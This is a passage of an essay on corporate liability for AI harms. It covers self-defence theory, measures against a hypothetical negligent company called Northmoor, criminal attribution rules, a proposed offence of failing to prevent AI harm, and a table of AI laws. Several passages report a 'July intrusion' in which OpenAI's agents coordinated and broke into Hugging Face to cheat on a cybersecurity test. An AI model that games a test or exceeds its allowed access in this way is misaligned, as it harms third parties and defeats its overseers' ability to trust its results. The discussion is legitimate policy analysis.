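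Most of this evidence is not public. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas mainly with blog posts, other public information and redacted documents, while OpenAI says it has cooperated. The lawsuit may force OpenAI to produce more evidence, but a settlement could end the case before a court makes any findings about who knew what.

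## Defensive measures against a culpable company

A court may need years to decide who knew what at OpenAI before the July intrusion. People who want to protect the public from a dangerous AI system have to act sooner, for example by asking a judge to stop a test, making the company pause its work, withdrawing its licence or freezing its funds. Philosophers of self-defence have studied when one person may harm another to stop a threat, but most of their examples involve individuals with guns, grenades or runaway cars. A company has no body to injure, and measures against it can easily harm people who have done nothing wrong.

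### Liability and the lesser evil

A would-be murderer is liable to defensive harm, so he loses his right against it. Christie explains in *Causation and Liability to Defensive Harm* that the attacker also cannot claim compensation for the harm and may not fight back, and that an outsider who intervenes should side with the victim. But liability differs from desert because, on the usual view, it gives nobody a reason to hurt the attacker once the danger is over.

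The engineer who diverts a trolley towards a workman needs a lesser-evil justification strong enough to override the right he still has. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she has to prevent much more harm than she causes. Many people also think someone would owe compensation for the workman's death.

Defensive harm must also be proportionate. A woman may not use a flamethrower to stop someone from slapping her, even if she has no other defence. If a man defends himself with a grenade that will also hit a bystander, two limits apply. Narrow proportionality limits the harm he may do to the attacker, though this can be more than the attacker threatened. Wide proportionality limits the harm he may do to the bystander, and is much stricter because she still has her right not to be harmed.

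Finally, the harm must be necessary. A defender has to choose the least harmful available method that is likely enough to work, though harm to a liable person counts for less in this comparison. For example, someone attacked on a ledge may push the attacker off, breaking the attacker's leg, even if the defender could have escaped by jumping and breaking his own arm. Suppose killing an attacker gives the victim a 90 per cent chance of survival. If breaking the attacker's arm would give only a 10 per cent chance, killing seems necessary, but if it would give a 70 per cent chance, killing may not be.

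### When the company is at fault and its staff are not

Theorists disagree about what makes someone liable. The original Northmoor case is a useful test because the company was negligent but all its staff had excuses.

On the culpability account, a person is liable only if he is to blame for the threat. In *Culpable Aggression*, Ferzan (2012) requires a would-be killer to act purposefully, knowingly or recklessly, without a justification or excuse. This excludes negligence, so the original Northmoor would not be liable. It would be liable if its board had ignored an auditor's warning that its teams did not share signs of danger. The blameless staff would not be liable in either case. Many people find the account too restrictive, because a careful driver would not be liable even as her well-maintained car skids towards a pedestrian. The philosopher Jeff McMahan summarises Ferzan's view as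 being that violence against innocent people like her is not justified, even when it is excusable.

McMahan himself defends the responsibility account, on which a person can be liable without being to blame. Michael Otsuka, who also defends it, requires that the person be of sound mind, control her actions and know that what she is doing is dangerous. The driver meets these conditions because she knew that driving can kill and chose to drive. If either she or the pedestrian has to suffer for the risk she took, it is fairer that she does. Northmoor also chose a dangerous activity, because it sells software for electricity networks and knows that a fault could cut off the power. It would therefore be liable even if it had not been negligent. But its engineers know about the danger too, so the account might make them liable as well. McMahan would answer that if only one party can bear the harm,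 it should be the most responsible one, which here is the company.

On Judith Jarvis Thomson's causal account, a party can be liable to defensive harm without being responsible for the threat. Suppose the wind blows a man down a well towards someone trapped at the bottom. Thomson thinks the trapped person may kill the falling man to survive, because he will otherwise violate that person's right to life. On this account, if Northmoor's system is going to black out a region tomorrow, Northmoor is liable however careful it has been. An operator about to send the fatal command might also be liable, because of the threat he poses rather than his employer's fault. Critics object that, on Thomson's reasoning, a falling stone would also violate rights. Her defenders can reply that only moral agents have duties to violate. An individualist would then put Northmoor in the same category as the stone,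 which has no right against being stopped.

On Jonathan Quong's moral-status account, people are liable to defensive harm when they mistakenly treat others as if they lacked rights. A homeowner who shoots at a stranger on her doorstep, mistaking him for his identical twin, an escaped murderer, is liable because she treats an innocent man as if he had no right to life. The careful driver is not liable, because prudent driving is a justified practice and nobody has a right that others refrain from it. A company whose rules forbid it to count harm to villagers would fit Quong's account well. Northmoor does not fit, because its mistake was about which version the testers had examined, not about anyone's rights. David Clark objects that people can also be liable because they are mistaken about whether they are endangering anybody. He seems right, since otherwise a company could avoid liability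 by never finding out whom it endangers.

The responsibility account is more plausible for companies than for people. Its critics say that it isn't permissible to kill someone just because she chose a slightly risky activity and then had terrible luck, but a pause in sales kills nobody directly. *Defensive Liability Without Culpability* (Bazargan 2016) also offers a more moderate version, in which the more responsible someone is, the more harm she is liable to. The careful driver might be liable to an injury but not to death. The pedestrian could still kill her if nothing less would save him, but part of the justification would be that her death was the lesser evil.

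Bazargan defends the idea of liability without blame using the case of an injured walker who breaks a window to get bandages from an empty cabin. The walker acts rightly but still owes the owner for the window. By the same reasoning, a blameless company may have to bear the cost of a recall.

A regulator usually has to act before anyone knows whether a product will cause harm. Northmoor's system will probably not cause a catastrophe in the next decade, and many theorists think a person can be liable only if he helps to cause an actual threat. Christie disputes this view with the case of six riflemen about to execute a prisoner unjustly. Only two of the rifles have real bullets, and none of the men knows which. The prisoner can scare off the whole squad by harming any one of them. Christie thinks it unfair to hold only the two men with bullets liable, because all six are doing the same thing.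 Similarly, if six companies ran the same unsafe test, it would be odd if a regulator could rightly restrain only the one whose system was going to escape.

### Rights that a company holds for other people

If liability means losing a right, a company can be liable only if it has rights to lose. List thinks companies have only derivative rights, which they hold because this serves the interests of others. A doctor's professional powers are similar, since she has them for the good of society, not because she matters more than other people. Northmoor can own property, hire staff and sign contracts because people benefit from an economy where companies can do these things. A human being's right to life is not derivative, because human beings matter in themselves.

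List bases this distinction on consciousness. He proposes that nothing matters in itself unless it has at least the potential for conscious experience. He rejects other criteria because requiring something to be human would exclude animals, requiring moral agency would exclude great apes, and counting every agent would include self-driving cars. Companies seem to lack the potential for consciousness, because they have nothing like the dense, rapid feedback of the human cortex. Ned Block's imaginary case, in which every person in China plays the part of one neuron in a giant brain, might be an exception, but no real company resembles it.

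If List is right, it may seem that nobody has to show that a company has forfeited anything. To decide whether to stop Northmoor's sales, a regulator need only ask whether the right to sell still serves the public. If it doesn't, the reason for the right is gone, even if Northmoor did nothing wrong. A hospital can likewise change its rules on who may prescribe a drug without accusing any doctor of misconduct.

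A right doesn't protect anyone if it lapses whenever an official thinks the public would be better off without it. People put their savings and careers into companies partly because officials cannot close them on a hunch. Derivative rights, which a company holds for other people's sake, therefore need some stability to protect those people. Fault is a sensible condition for losing these rights because a company has some control over whether it is at fault. Similarly, a trustee who is careless with a child's inheritance can lose her powers over the money, even though she held them for the child's sake, while the child keeps his claim to it. Northmoor's fault could likewise remove protections that it held for other people's sake without removing any of those people's rights.

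Some theorists explain liability without forfeiture by saying that rights have exceptions from the start, so a would-be murderer never had a right against harm while he was attacking. Others compare liability to owing tax, which a person can do without having lost any right through misconduct. These ideas suit companies well, because legislators can write exceptions into a company's rights when creating them. For example, a licence might allow Northmoor to sell its system only while the system meets a safety standard.

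Both arguments are partly right. Officials may stop a grave and obvious danger even if the company has done nothing to lose its rights. When the danger is uncertain or the measure is severe, a blameless company has a stronger case for being left alone.

A person who is liable to defensive measures may not fight back. For a company, this would rule out hiding a copy of a banned system on servers abroad. The company may still appeal the ban in court, because the right to appeal also serves the public by letting judges correct officials' mistakes.

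### Harm that reaches the members

Spillover is the harm that a measure aimed at a company does to blameless people connected with it. Feinberg thought some of it was unavoidable, because "what harms the group as a whole necessarily harms its members." He also saw this as a difficulty, since one would expect only the group to bear the burden when only the group is at fault, but the burden falls on people who are not at fault.

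Feinberg's "necessarily" is too strong for companies. If a judge orders Northmoor to compare version numbers before every sale, the company loses some freedom but its staff lose nothing. If a regulator bans one product and Northmoor moves the team to another, the company may miss its targets while everyone keeps their job. Feinberg's claim is closer to the truth when a measure takes away money, since a company's money eventually goes to people.

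Feinberg also described groups whose members willingly share liability. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such groups have a "large community of interest", in which each member's welfare depends on everyone else's. Its example is clans in places so harsh that people must stay together to survive, where custom allows a whole clan to be punished for one member's wrong. Few companies are like this. A Northmoor engineer can leave for a competitor, and the person who cleans her office may not know what the company sells.

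The political theorist Toni Erskine raises the same problem about states. She holds that a state can be morally responsible, but warns that punishing a "delinquent" state can harm citizens who did nothing wrong. Citizens are usually in a worse position than employees, because changing countries is much harder than changing jobs. But an employee whose visa depends on her employer may find it just as hard to leave.

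The problem would be smaller if members were liable just because they belonged to the group. Petersen (2026), in *Collective Responsibility and Liability to Harm in War*, examines whether soldiers who fight for an unjust cause could be liable in this way. She argues that collective responsibility can affect members' rights only if some of it passes to them as individuals, since it is hard to see how responsibility that stays with the group could make any of them liable. She thinks that on the theories of French and of List and Pettit, responsibility for an unjust war would pass mainly to leaders.

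Petersen also considers a theory of authority that Saba Bazargan-Forward, who earlier published as Bazargan, proposed in 2022. On this theory, a person who decides what another will do gives the other a special reason to act, and becomes accountable for what the other does. When Northmoor's release committee tells a clerk to send out a contract, the committee is accountable for the clerk's act, but the clerk isn't accountable for the committee's decision. In a shared project, everyone decides and acts for everyone else, so each is accountable for what the others do, and a soldier who never fired a shot might be accountable for what his comrades did.

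Petersen argues that the theory fails for soldiers who contribute nothing. A soldier has authority over his comrades only while he does his part, and if he loses that authority, he is no longer accountable for them. An engineer who did no work all year would escape accountability for her colleagues for the same reason. The theory might still make her hard-working colleagues accountable for each other's conduct, but nobody's conduct at Northmoor was culpable.

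Harm that spills over onto blameless staff must therefore pass the stricter test of wide proportionality, as harm to a bystander must. If List is right that companies do not matter in themselves, this test also becomes the more important one, because closing a company would then be bad only for its effects on people and would not be much like killing someone.

### From court orders to frozen accounts

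Lost wages are much easier to justify than injuries or deaths, because an employer can repay wages later. An engineer also has a right to the pay Northmoor owes her, but no right that its product stay on sale. If customers stopped buying it, she might lose her job without anyone having wronged her. Like homeowners whose houses the government demolishes to build a road, she may deserve compensation but may not use force to prevent the loss. A fall in Northmoor's share price is even easier to justify, at least for investors who could afford the loss.

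People who lose their jobs can also lose their homes, so a measure that puts five hundred people out of work needs a better reason than a measure that delays a bonus.

An injunction, which California has asked for against OpenAI, can be very precise. If monitoring every dangerous test would protect the public well enough, a ban on such tests would be unnecessary. But the milder order has to be likely to work, and a judge would have good reason to doubt that it would if the company had ignored a similar order before.

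An ordered pause is harder to assess, because it can take away a product that protects people. The Northmoor system discussed earlier prevents forty deaths a year, causes an average of ten and needs six weeks of testing to fix. If a regulator orders it switched off for those six weeks, the pause will cause three or four more deaths on average than it prevents, and the repair will take a little over four months to prevent that many deaths.

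But if engineers could repair a copy while the original kept running, the public would get the same repair without the extra deaths, and the shutdown would look unnecessary. A supporter of the shutdown might reply that causing deaths is harder to justify than allowing them, and that Northmoor would cause the catastrophe but only fail to prevent the ordinary blackouts. But the regulator would be taking away protection that people already had, which weakens this reply. A stronger reply would be that the average is unreliable, for example because the testers have found that the fault is much more likely this winter.

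Withdrawing a company's licence may end the business, so it needs more evidence than a pause does. One mismatch between two versions would hardly be enough. The evidence might be enough if Northmoor had failed to make the repair during an earlier pause, or had secretly kept selling the system. The regulator could reduce the spillover by letting another company take over maintaining the systems that hospitals already relied on.

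An asset freeze stops a company from spending or moving its money. It can be a defensive measure if the money would pay for the threat, as when Northmoor is about to rent computers to run a system that a regulator has banned. Freezing the wages account would not make the system safer, so it would fail the test of necessity. A judge can avoid most of the spillover by blocking only the payment for the computers.

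### Force against employees

A company's culpability does not permit anyone to use force against its employees. On every account of liability, a person's liability depends on her own conduct or the threat she herself poses. An engineer who worked carefully does not become liable because two departments failed to exchange a document.

One thought experiment might seem to support attacks on people who play a small part in a harm. A man is trying to drown someone in a bathtub and offers twenty dollars to anyone who helps. A hundred and ten people each pour in a litre of water, although a hundred litres would be enough. Many people think the victim is permitted to kill one of the helpers if that is the only way to escape, even though no single litre makes a difference. Someone who believed that an AI company was about to cause a catastrophe might compare its engineers to the helpers.

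The comparison fails. The helpers know they are drowning someone, while Northmoor's engineers think they are preventing blackouts. Engineers at another company may suspect their work is dangerous, but attacking one of them would not stop the company, because a colleague would take over her work. The victim in the bathtub also has no other way out, whereas people who fear an AI company can go to regulators, courts, journalists and elected politicians. This also applies to a culpable chief executive. She may deserve to lose her job or face prosecution, but that does not permit anyone to injure her.

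An attacker could also be wrong about the danger or about what the employee does. He would then be like the homeowner who shoots at the murderer's twin. On both the responsibility account and Quong's, he would himself be liable to defensive harm, even if he sincerely believed he was saving lives.

### What fault adds to danger

Officials do not need to show that a company is culpable before they stop a dangerous activity. If airliners of the same model start crashing for no known reason, an aviation authority can ground the rest before anyone discovers whether the manufacturer was careless. It could justify this as the lesser evil, because grounding the aircraft is expensive and inconvenient, while another crash could kill hundreds of people. A judge could similarly order a company to monitor its AI tests without deciding whether it had been reckless.

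Fault affects how people should share the burden of staying safe. Ford argues that someone who faces a blameless threat must accept an equal share of the burden or risk if this would let both parties survive, and that this obligation weakens as the other party becomes more culpable. Suppose the public could avoid a blackout either by spending £10 million on generators or by making Northmoor spend £10 million on repairs. There would be a case for splitting the bill if Northmoor were blameless, but if it had been reckless, it should pay nearly all of it. The comparison is imperfect because Ford is concerned with people, who have a stronger claim to survive than a company does.

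Quong denies that culpability affects how much defensive harm is proportionate. He imagines two muggers who threaten to do the same thing, one freely and the other under mild pressure from someone else. It seems wrong that one victim could use more force than the other. Quong thinks the limit depends on the importance of the right at stake. His view is persuasive about how much force is needed to stop a threat, since a blackout caused by a negligent company is as deadly as one caused by a reckless company. But people can need the same protection from both companies and still have good reason to make the reckless one pay more.

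A culpable company also has less standing to complain about defensive measures. If Northmoor removed the control that let operators switch off one substation at a time, a regulator might have to shut down the entire system to make it safe. Northmoor could not reasonably object that a smaller shutdown would have been enough, because it had made a smaller shutdown impossible.

A company might weaken its complaint by making its product seem dangerous, even if there was no danger. If a prankster points a realistic toy gun at a stranger and the stranger hits him, many people think the stranger has not wronged him. Suppose Northmoor falsely tells investors that its new system can take control of any electricity network in the country, and a regulator believes this and orders a pause. Northmoor would have a weak claim to compensation, much weaker than that of a company that had described its product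 honestly and lost six weeks of sales because the regulator misread a test report.

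## Regulating and punishing the company

A regulator can stop a dangerous product without deciding who was to blame for it. Most serious crimes, however, require both a guilty act and a guilty state of mind, so a court trying a company needs an attribution rule, which specifies whose acts and states of mind count as the company's.

Suppose Northmoor's system has failed and ten thousand people have died. The staff are still blameless, but the company is negligent because nobody compared the version it tested with the version it sold. A good attribution rule would let a court find the company at fault without first finding a guilty employee. It would also let the court acquit a company that had taken every reasonable precaution, because such a company is not at fault even if its system causes harm.

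### Rules that depend on a guilty person

American federal courts apply *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer". As Slabe (2026) explains in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, this rule makes a company responsible for what its employees do within the scope of their employment and for its benefit. It applies to employees of any rank. In 1972 an appeals court upheld the conviction of Hilton Hotels because a purchasing agent at one hotel had threatened a supplier with a boycott, although his managers had told him not to. A court can therefore use the rule to convict a careful company for one disobedient employee's crime, but not to convict Northmoor, where no employee committed a crime.

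English courts traditionally used the identification doctrine, under which only the people who serve as a company's "directing mind" can make it guilty. A large company has few such people. Petrin's *AI Accountability from the Outside In* (2026) traces the doctrine, which defeated the prosecution in the *Herald* case, to a 1915 House of Lords decision. In 1971 the House of Lords cleared the supermarket chain Tesco of misleading customers about a price, partly because the shop manager who had failed to check the shelves was too junior to be part of the company's directing mind.

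Parliament has since widened the rule, starting with economic crimes in 2023. A court can now convict a company if a senior manager committed the offence while acting within the scope of their authority. This would help against a company whose regional director takes bribes without the board's knowledge. It would not help against Northmoor, because the rule still requires a senior manager who committed the offence. The head of security might well count as a senior manager, but she did nothing criminal.

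### Adding up what employees know

In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer withdrew more than $10,000 in cash on 31 occasions, each time by presenting several cheques for less than $10,000 each. The law required the bank to report withdrawals of that size, but it filed no reports. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew within the scope of their jobs. If one employee knew about the withdrawals and another knew the reporting rule, the bank knew both. The appeals court approved this instruction, reasoning that companies divide up knowledge and should not escape liability by doing so.

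The Bank of New England case gives little support for convicting a company whose staff and procedures were all reasonably conscientious. The rule seems to fit Northmoor, whose testers knew which version they had examined and whose security team knew which version was going on sale. But the bank's crime required a wilful failure as well as knowledge, and the appeals court also relied on evidence that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its reporting duties.

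Courts have since disagreed about how far to take the idea. Petrin cites American decisions that recognise "collective scienter", a guilty state of mind assembled from several employees. In 2010, however, the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, refused to combine the knowledge of innocent employees to show that a government contractor had knowingly made false claims.

The Washington court's caution seems right, because Northmoor never put its two pieces of evidence together. Its employees' combined knowledge is better evidence of negligence, since it shows what the company could have discovered from its own files.

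### Rules that look at the organisation

Britain eventually changed the law under which the ferry company had gone free. Under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, a company is guilty if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and is a gross breach of a duty of care. Senior management must have played a substantial part in the breach, but no manager has to be guilty of anything. Prosecutors would still struggle to convict Northmoor, because a gross breach means conduct far below what could reasonably be expected of the company. A single missing check probably doesn't qualify, though ignoring an auditor's warning about it might.

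Slabe notes that Australia has experimented with locating fault in a company's culture. Under its federal Criminal Code, a court can find that a company intended an offence, knew of it or was reckless about it if the company's culture encouraged or tolerated breaking the law. Culture includes attitudes, policies and ordinary practices, so prosecutors can look beyond written rules that staff ignore. But they have seldom relied on these provisions, because a company's culture is hard to prove and a company with thousands of staff may have many different cultures.

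The same Code has a less well-known provision on negligence that fits Northmoor's case much better. A court may look at the company's conduct as a whole and find it negligent even if no individual was. Evidence of that negligence can include the company's failure to provide adequate systems for getting information to the people who needed it, which is almost exactly what went wrong between the two teams. The provision helps only where negligence is enough for the offence, and someone's conduct must still count as the company's act.

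Britain has also created offences of failing to prevent certain crimes. Slabe describes the most recent of these offences, failing to prevent fraud. The prosecution must prove that a person associated with a large organisation committed fraud intending to benefit it. The organisation is then guilty unless it proves, on the balance of probabilities, that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. The fraudster's seniority doesn't matter because the court judges the company by its own precautions, but the company can't be convicted unless an associated person committed fraud.

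| Rule | What makes the company guilty | Could a court find Northmoor at fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Respondeat superior | A crime by any employee, within her job and for the company's benefit | No |
| Identification doctrine | A crime by a directing mind | No |
| Senior-manager rule | A crime by a senior manager acting within their authority | No |
| Collective knowledge | Knowledge spread among employees, with whatever else the offence requires | Perhaps, but it would overstate what Northmoor was aware of |
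| Corporate manslaughter | A gross failure in how the company organises its work | Only if the missing check was a gross failure |
| Australia's Criminal Code | A culture that tolerates crime, or conduct that is negligent as a whole | Yes, where the offence requires only negligence |
| Failing to prevent fraud | A fraud by an associated person, without reasonable procedures to prevent it | No |

### When an AI system did the act

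Most of these rules assume that a human performed the guilty act. Slabe points out that if people had done what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, they would have committed a series of crimes. But an AI system is not a legal person, an employee or a senior manager, and he concludes that the conduct was "criminal in substance" but not covered by the law.

As Petrin notes, the law recognises that a person can act through a machine. For example, someone who burgles a house by sending a robot through a window is still guilty of burglary. The comparison fails for the July intrusion because nobody at OpenAI sent the agents to Hugging Face, and it becomes less useful as AI systems do more things that their operators did not foresee.

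Petrin is less worried than Slabe about gaps in the law. He thinks they are probably rare, because one can usually trace the harm an AI system does to a company's failures in design, training, testing or supervision. The exceptions he allows are cases where everybody took reasonable care and the system still caused harm that nobody could have foreseen, and offences that require an intention or knowledge that no person or company behind the system had.

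If everyone took reasonable care, including the company, the law of fault has no gap. The harm is like the stampede in the town centre, where the victims may need compensation but nobody is to blame. The difficulty lies with offences that require knowledge, and the July intrusion seems to be an example. Ordinary hacking law does not cover a company that carelessly lets its software break into other people's computers, and this is a bigger obstacle than the fact that an AI system did the hacking.

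### An artificial employee

The American law professor Mihailis Diamantis would solve the problem by changing who can count as an employee. In *Employed Algorithms* (2023), he proposes that the law treat an AI system's conduct as a company's own if the company controls the system and benefits from what it does. The existing rules of corporate liability would then apply. In Slabe's summary, courts would infer a guilty state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct.

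The proposal would treat people and machines alike. If a company is held responsible for what its clerks do but not for what its software does, it has a reason to replace the clerks with software. However, Petrin sees no sign yet that courts or legislatures want to recognise AI systems as legal agents. He adds that it would be hard to prove that a system had acted within the scope of its assigned tasks. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into another company to cheat on a cybersecurity test they were supposed to take, which could be seen as doing the task badly or as acting outside its scope.

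Slabe calls the idea elegant but has three objections:

- Respondeat superior takes no account of a company's precautions, so a careful company would be as guilty as a careless one.
- An AI system has no state of mind, and a pattern of conduct from which to infer one may be difficult and expensive to prove.
- Prosecutors would have to fit what the system did to the definition of a crime written for people.

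The July intrusion makes the second objection look weaker than the others. Slabe himself cites METR and Redwood Research's finding that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. This is a clear pattern in how the agents behaved, though it does not show what OpenAI knew. The first objection is the most serious. Diamantis's rule would let a court convict Northmoor without a guilty employee, but it would also let the court convict a company that had compared every version and done everything else right.

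### An offence of failing to prevent AI harm

Slabe proposes a new offence modelled on failing to prevent fraud. The prosecution would have to prove two things:

1. An AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by statute. There would be no need to show that the system knew or intended anything.
2. The defendant developed the system and deployed it, which includes using it internally.

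The company would have a defence if it could prove it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the system from causing such harm, or from materially assisting or encouraging it. In the British offence that Slabe adapts, the company only has to show that it more likely than not did so.

After the blackout, prosecutors could easily prove both elements against Northmoor. The trial would rightly focus on whether a reasonable company would have checked that its testers and its security team had worked on the same version. The offence would also cover OpenAI's tests, since internal use counts as deployment, provided the damage to Hugging Face was above the threshold, for which Slabe does not suggest a figure.

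Slabe calls this, in substance, a negligence offence with the burden of persuasion reversed. If the jury thought it equally likely that the company had been careful or careless, it would have to convict. His reason is that the company has the evidence, which is a good reason in a case like OpenAI's, where outsiders still do not know who approved the restart of the tests. Reversing the burden would be much harder to defend if the accused were a person facing prison. A company's rights are derivative, so it has less claim to the full protection people get, although its employees and shareholders still have an interest in a fair trial.

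The offence has some weaknesses. It convicts a company that missed a danger of the same crime as one that ignored an auditor's warning, and leaves the judge to distinguish them at sentencing. Guilt also depends on luck, since Northmoor would commit no offence until the power failed. And companies might respond by producing more paperwork. Slabe says a responsible laboratory would have little to worry about, but there is no settled idea yet of what precautions are reasonable for a system that can discover unknown software flaws, so a jury may be swayed by the sheer amount of documentation.

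He considers dropping the defence and rejects the idea. He thinks strict liability may suit civil claims or minor regulatory offences, such as missing a reporting deadline. But convicting a company that could prove it had done everything right would no longer express condemnation.

### What a conviction can do

As Slabe puts it, damages move money from one party to another without any finding on whether someone did wrong, whereas a conviction publicly condemns the company. That condemnation matters most when the victim does not sue. Hugging Face partnered with OpenAI to repair the damage, which was sensible for a smaller company that depends on others in its industry, but it meant that no court judged what OpenAI had done.

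A court can also restrict and reform a convicted company. List compares restrictions on a company's operations to a prisoner's loss of liberty. Slabe suggests that courts could order a company to withdraw a model, or put the company on probation while it builds a compliance programme under supervision. Banks already face measures like these. When TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 over its failure to guard against money laundering, it agreed to pay about $3 billion in penalties and accept an outside monitor, and a regulator capped the size of its American retail business.

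Suppose Northmoor could save $5 million by skipping a test, and prosecutors catch one in ten companies that do this. The fine would have to exceed $50 million to deter it. But in the original example, Northmoor did not omit the check to save money, since nobody had thought of it. The threat of a fine could help only by giving the directors a reason to pay someone to look for gaps they had overlooked.

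Deterrence is weaker still when disasters are rare. If the chance of a catastrophe is one in a thousand each year, an executive who plans to leave in five years has a 99.5 per cent chance of leaving before one happens. She may care a lot about the public, but the prospect of being prosecuted afterwards gives her little extra reason to prevent a catastrophe. This is a strong argument for regulating the risk instead of waiting until harm occurs.

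### Objections to punishing companies

Punishment is supposed to hurt, but a company feels nothing. Slabe repeats an old legal joke that a corporation has "no soul to damn and no body to kick". A collectivist can answer that a fine or a ban frustrates the company's goals, which is the nearest thing it has to suffering. This will not satisfy someone who thinks punishment is justified because the guilty deserve to suffer. If List is right that companies do not matter in themselves, frustrating a company's goals is not bad for anyone unless it affects people. The case for punishing companies must therefore rest on condemnation, deterrence and reform.

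Slabe answers that a conviction "reaches through the legal fiction to the humans behind it", meaning shareholders with money at risk and officers with careers to protect. But that strengthens the next objection, because many of those people are innocent. In 2002 a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice over documents concerning its client Enron. The firm stopped auditing public companies, and most of its 28,000 American employees, who had never worked for Enron, had to find other jobs. Three years later the Supreme Court overturned the conviction.

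Arthur Andersen's collapse is a reason to choose penalties that limit harm to innocent people. Probation, a monitor or a ban on one product can cost shareholders money without putting everyone out of work. The collapse is also a reason to consider side effects that no judge has ordered, such as customers leaving as soon as prosecutors announce a charge. It is a weaker reason never to convict a company, because courts imprison guilty parents even though this also harms their innocent children.

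Critics may say that prosecutors should pursue individuals rather than the company, because a manager who fears prison will behave more carefully than one who expects the shareholders to pay a fine. American law already allows this. Slabe cites two Supreme Court cases, *Dotterweich* (1943) and *Park* (1975), which upheld the convictions of senior officers for violations by their employees. The officers need not have known of the violation, though they had a defence if they were powerless to prevent it. As a policy adviser in Australia, Slabe led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offences under which a negligent officer could go to prison for up to 25 years.

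Holding executives personally liable is the right approach when someone at the top was culpable. When nobody was, it punishes a blameless person for the sake of good results, which is worse than fining a company because a person matters in herself. It can also encourage companies to choose who will take the blame. The criminologist John Braithwaite found in the 1980s that some drug companies had what their executives called a "vice-president responsible for going to jail". Prosecutors who can charge only individuals may end up charging whoever signed the form, while the procedure that misled her stays in place. Australia's workplace offences have the advantage of also exposing the employer to fines in the tens of millions.

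### Licensing companies that can answer for what they do

List proposes that regulators act before a disaster to prevent responsibility shortfalls. Before a powerful organisation received its charter or operating licence, it would have to show that it had procedures that made it fit to be held responsible, much as universities have to meet legal requirements before they receive accreditation. List concludes that if the *Herald*'s owner was really too disorganised to be a responsible agent, nobody should have let it run a ferry service.

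If only a well-organised company can be culpable, a company might gain by staying disorganised. List's proposal removes this advantage, because a company that stayed disorganised would have to give up its business.

An inspector could have a tester at Northmoor submit a mock report of a serious fault, and see whether it reached the release committee and stopped the sale. She could not rely on the company's organisation chart or written rules. She would have to return regularly, because a company can pass an inspection and then let its procedures lapse.

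A licence of this kind would not guarantee safety, because an agent can meet all of List's conditions and still be negligent. The original Northmoor would probably have qualified for one. To prevent the blackout, a regulator would also need ordinary safety rules, such as requiring companies to test the version they sell.

Pettit offers a different reason to hold companies responsible, which he calls a developmental rationale. Parents hold a teenager responsible for things she cannot yet fully manage, partly because treating her as responsible helps her become so. Similarly, holding a company responsible before it has good procedures for judging right and wrong gives the company's members a reason to create them. On Pettit's argument, the public can do this without first deciding whether the company is already fit for blame.

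The two approaches differ in who bears the risk while the company learns. A teenager who neglects her homework mostly harms herself, but a company that learns by causing blackouts harms the public. The developmental approach seems suitable for a new company selling scheduling software, while a company whose first mistake could kill thousands should have to qualify beforehand, as a pilot does. Treating an agent as more responsible than it is also involves some pretence. That may be harmless in a public rebuke or a small fine, but a criminal court should not convict a company on the theory that it will deserve the conviction later.

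### What AI companies have to do now

The main AI laws and proposals require companies to write down how they manage serious risks and to report when something goes wrong. No major AI statute yet requires a company to show, before it trains a powerful model, that it can answer for its conduct. In the table, "operations" means the calculations a developer performs to train a model.

| Law | Who must comply | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
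|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with fuller duties for those with revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Publish safety protocols, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
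| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of the most capable models, presumptively those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Evaluate models, assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents, keep models secure | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties apply since August 2025, and the European Commission has had power to enforce them since August 2026 |
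| FRONTIER Act | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, in three tiers | Publish reports on models and report incidents, with frameworks and outside audits for larger developers | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | A bill in Congress, apparently not yet passed |

*California SB 53* (2025) concerns "catastrophic risk" from the most advanced models, so it would not cover Northmoor unless the company had trained such a model itself. Its most interesting feature for corporate accountability is a penalty for large developers that fail to comply with their own frameworks. A company that publishes a rule against releasing dangerous systems can therefore break the law by ignoring it. But because the company writes the rule itself, the easiest way to avoid a penalty is to promise very little.

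Before passing SB 53, the California Legislature narrowed the bill's ban on false or misleading statements to exempt those that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. A sincere but careless statement is therefore not exempt. If a developer's testers had examined an earlier model than the one being released, its press officer might still announce, sincerely and with good reason, that the developer had tested the released model. A court would then have to decide whether the statement must be reasonable for her or for the company, which is again the problem of attribution.

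Developers generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours in some cases, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by the law firm ZwillGen. They are also barred from stopping certain employees from disclosing dangers to public safety. But the new state laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report the July intrusion, according to an analysis by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena that Slabe cites. The California Legislature had limited some categories of incident to those that result in harm, so the intrusion may not have counted. This limit makes the law less useful as a warning system, because a harmless escape can reveal that a company's safeguards don't work before a later one hurts someone.

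The European rules come closest to basing penalties on the company's own fault. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model that has broken the rules "intentionally or negligently". In a 2023 case about data protection fines against the property company Deutsche Wohnen, the EU's Court of Justice held that authorities could fine a company without first attributing the breach to an identified person, but only if they showed that the company had acted intentionally or negligently. If the court reads the AI Act the same way, the Commission could fine a careless company even if no employee was guilty, but could not fine a careful one.

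The penalties also differ greatly in size. For a company with $5 billion in annual revenue, SB 53's maximum of $1 million for one violation is less than two hours' revenue. The European maximum would be $150 million. Under the FRONTIER Act, a violation that lasted 30 days could cost $30 million.

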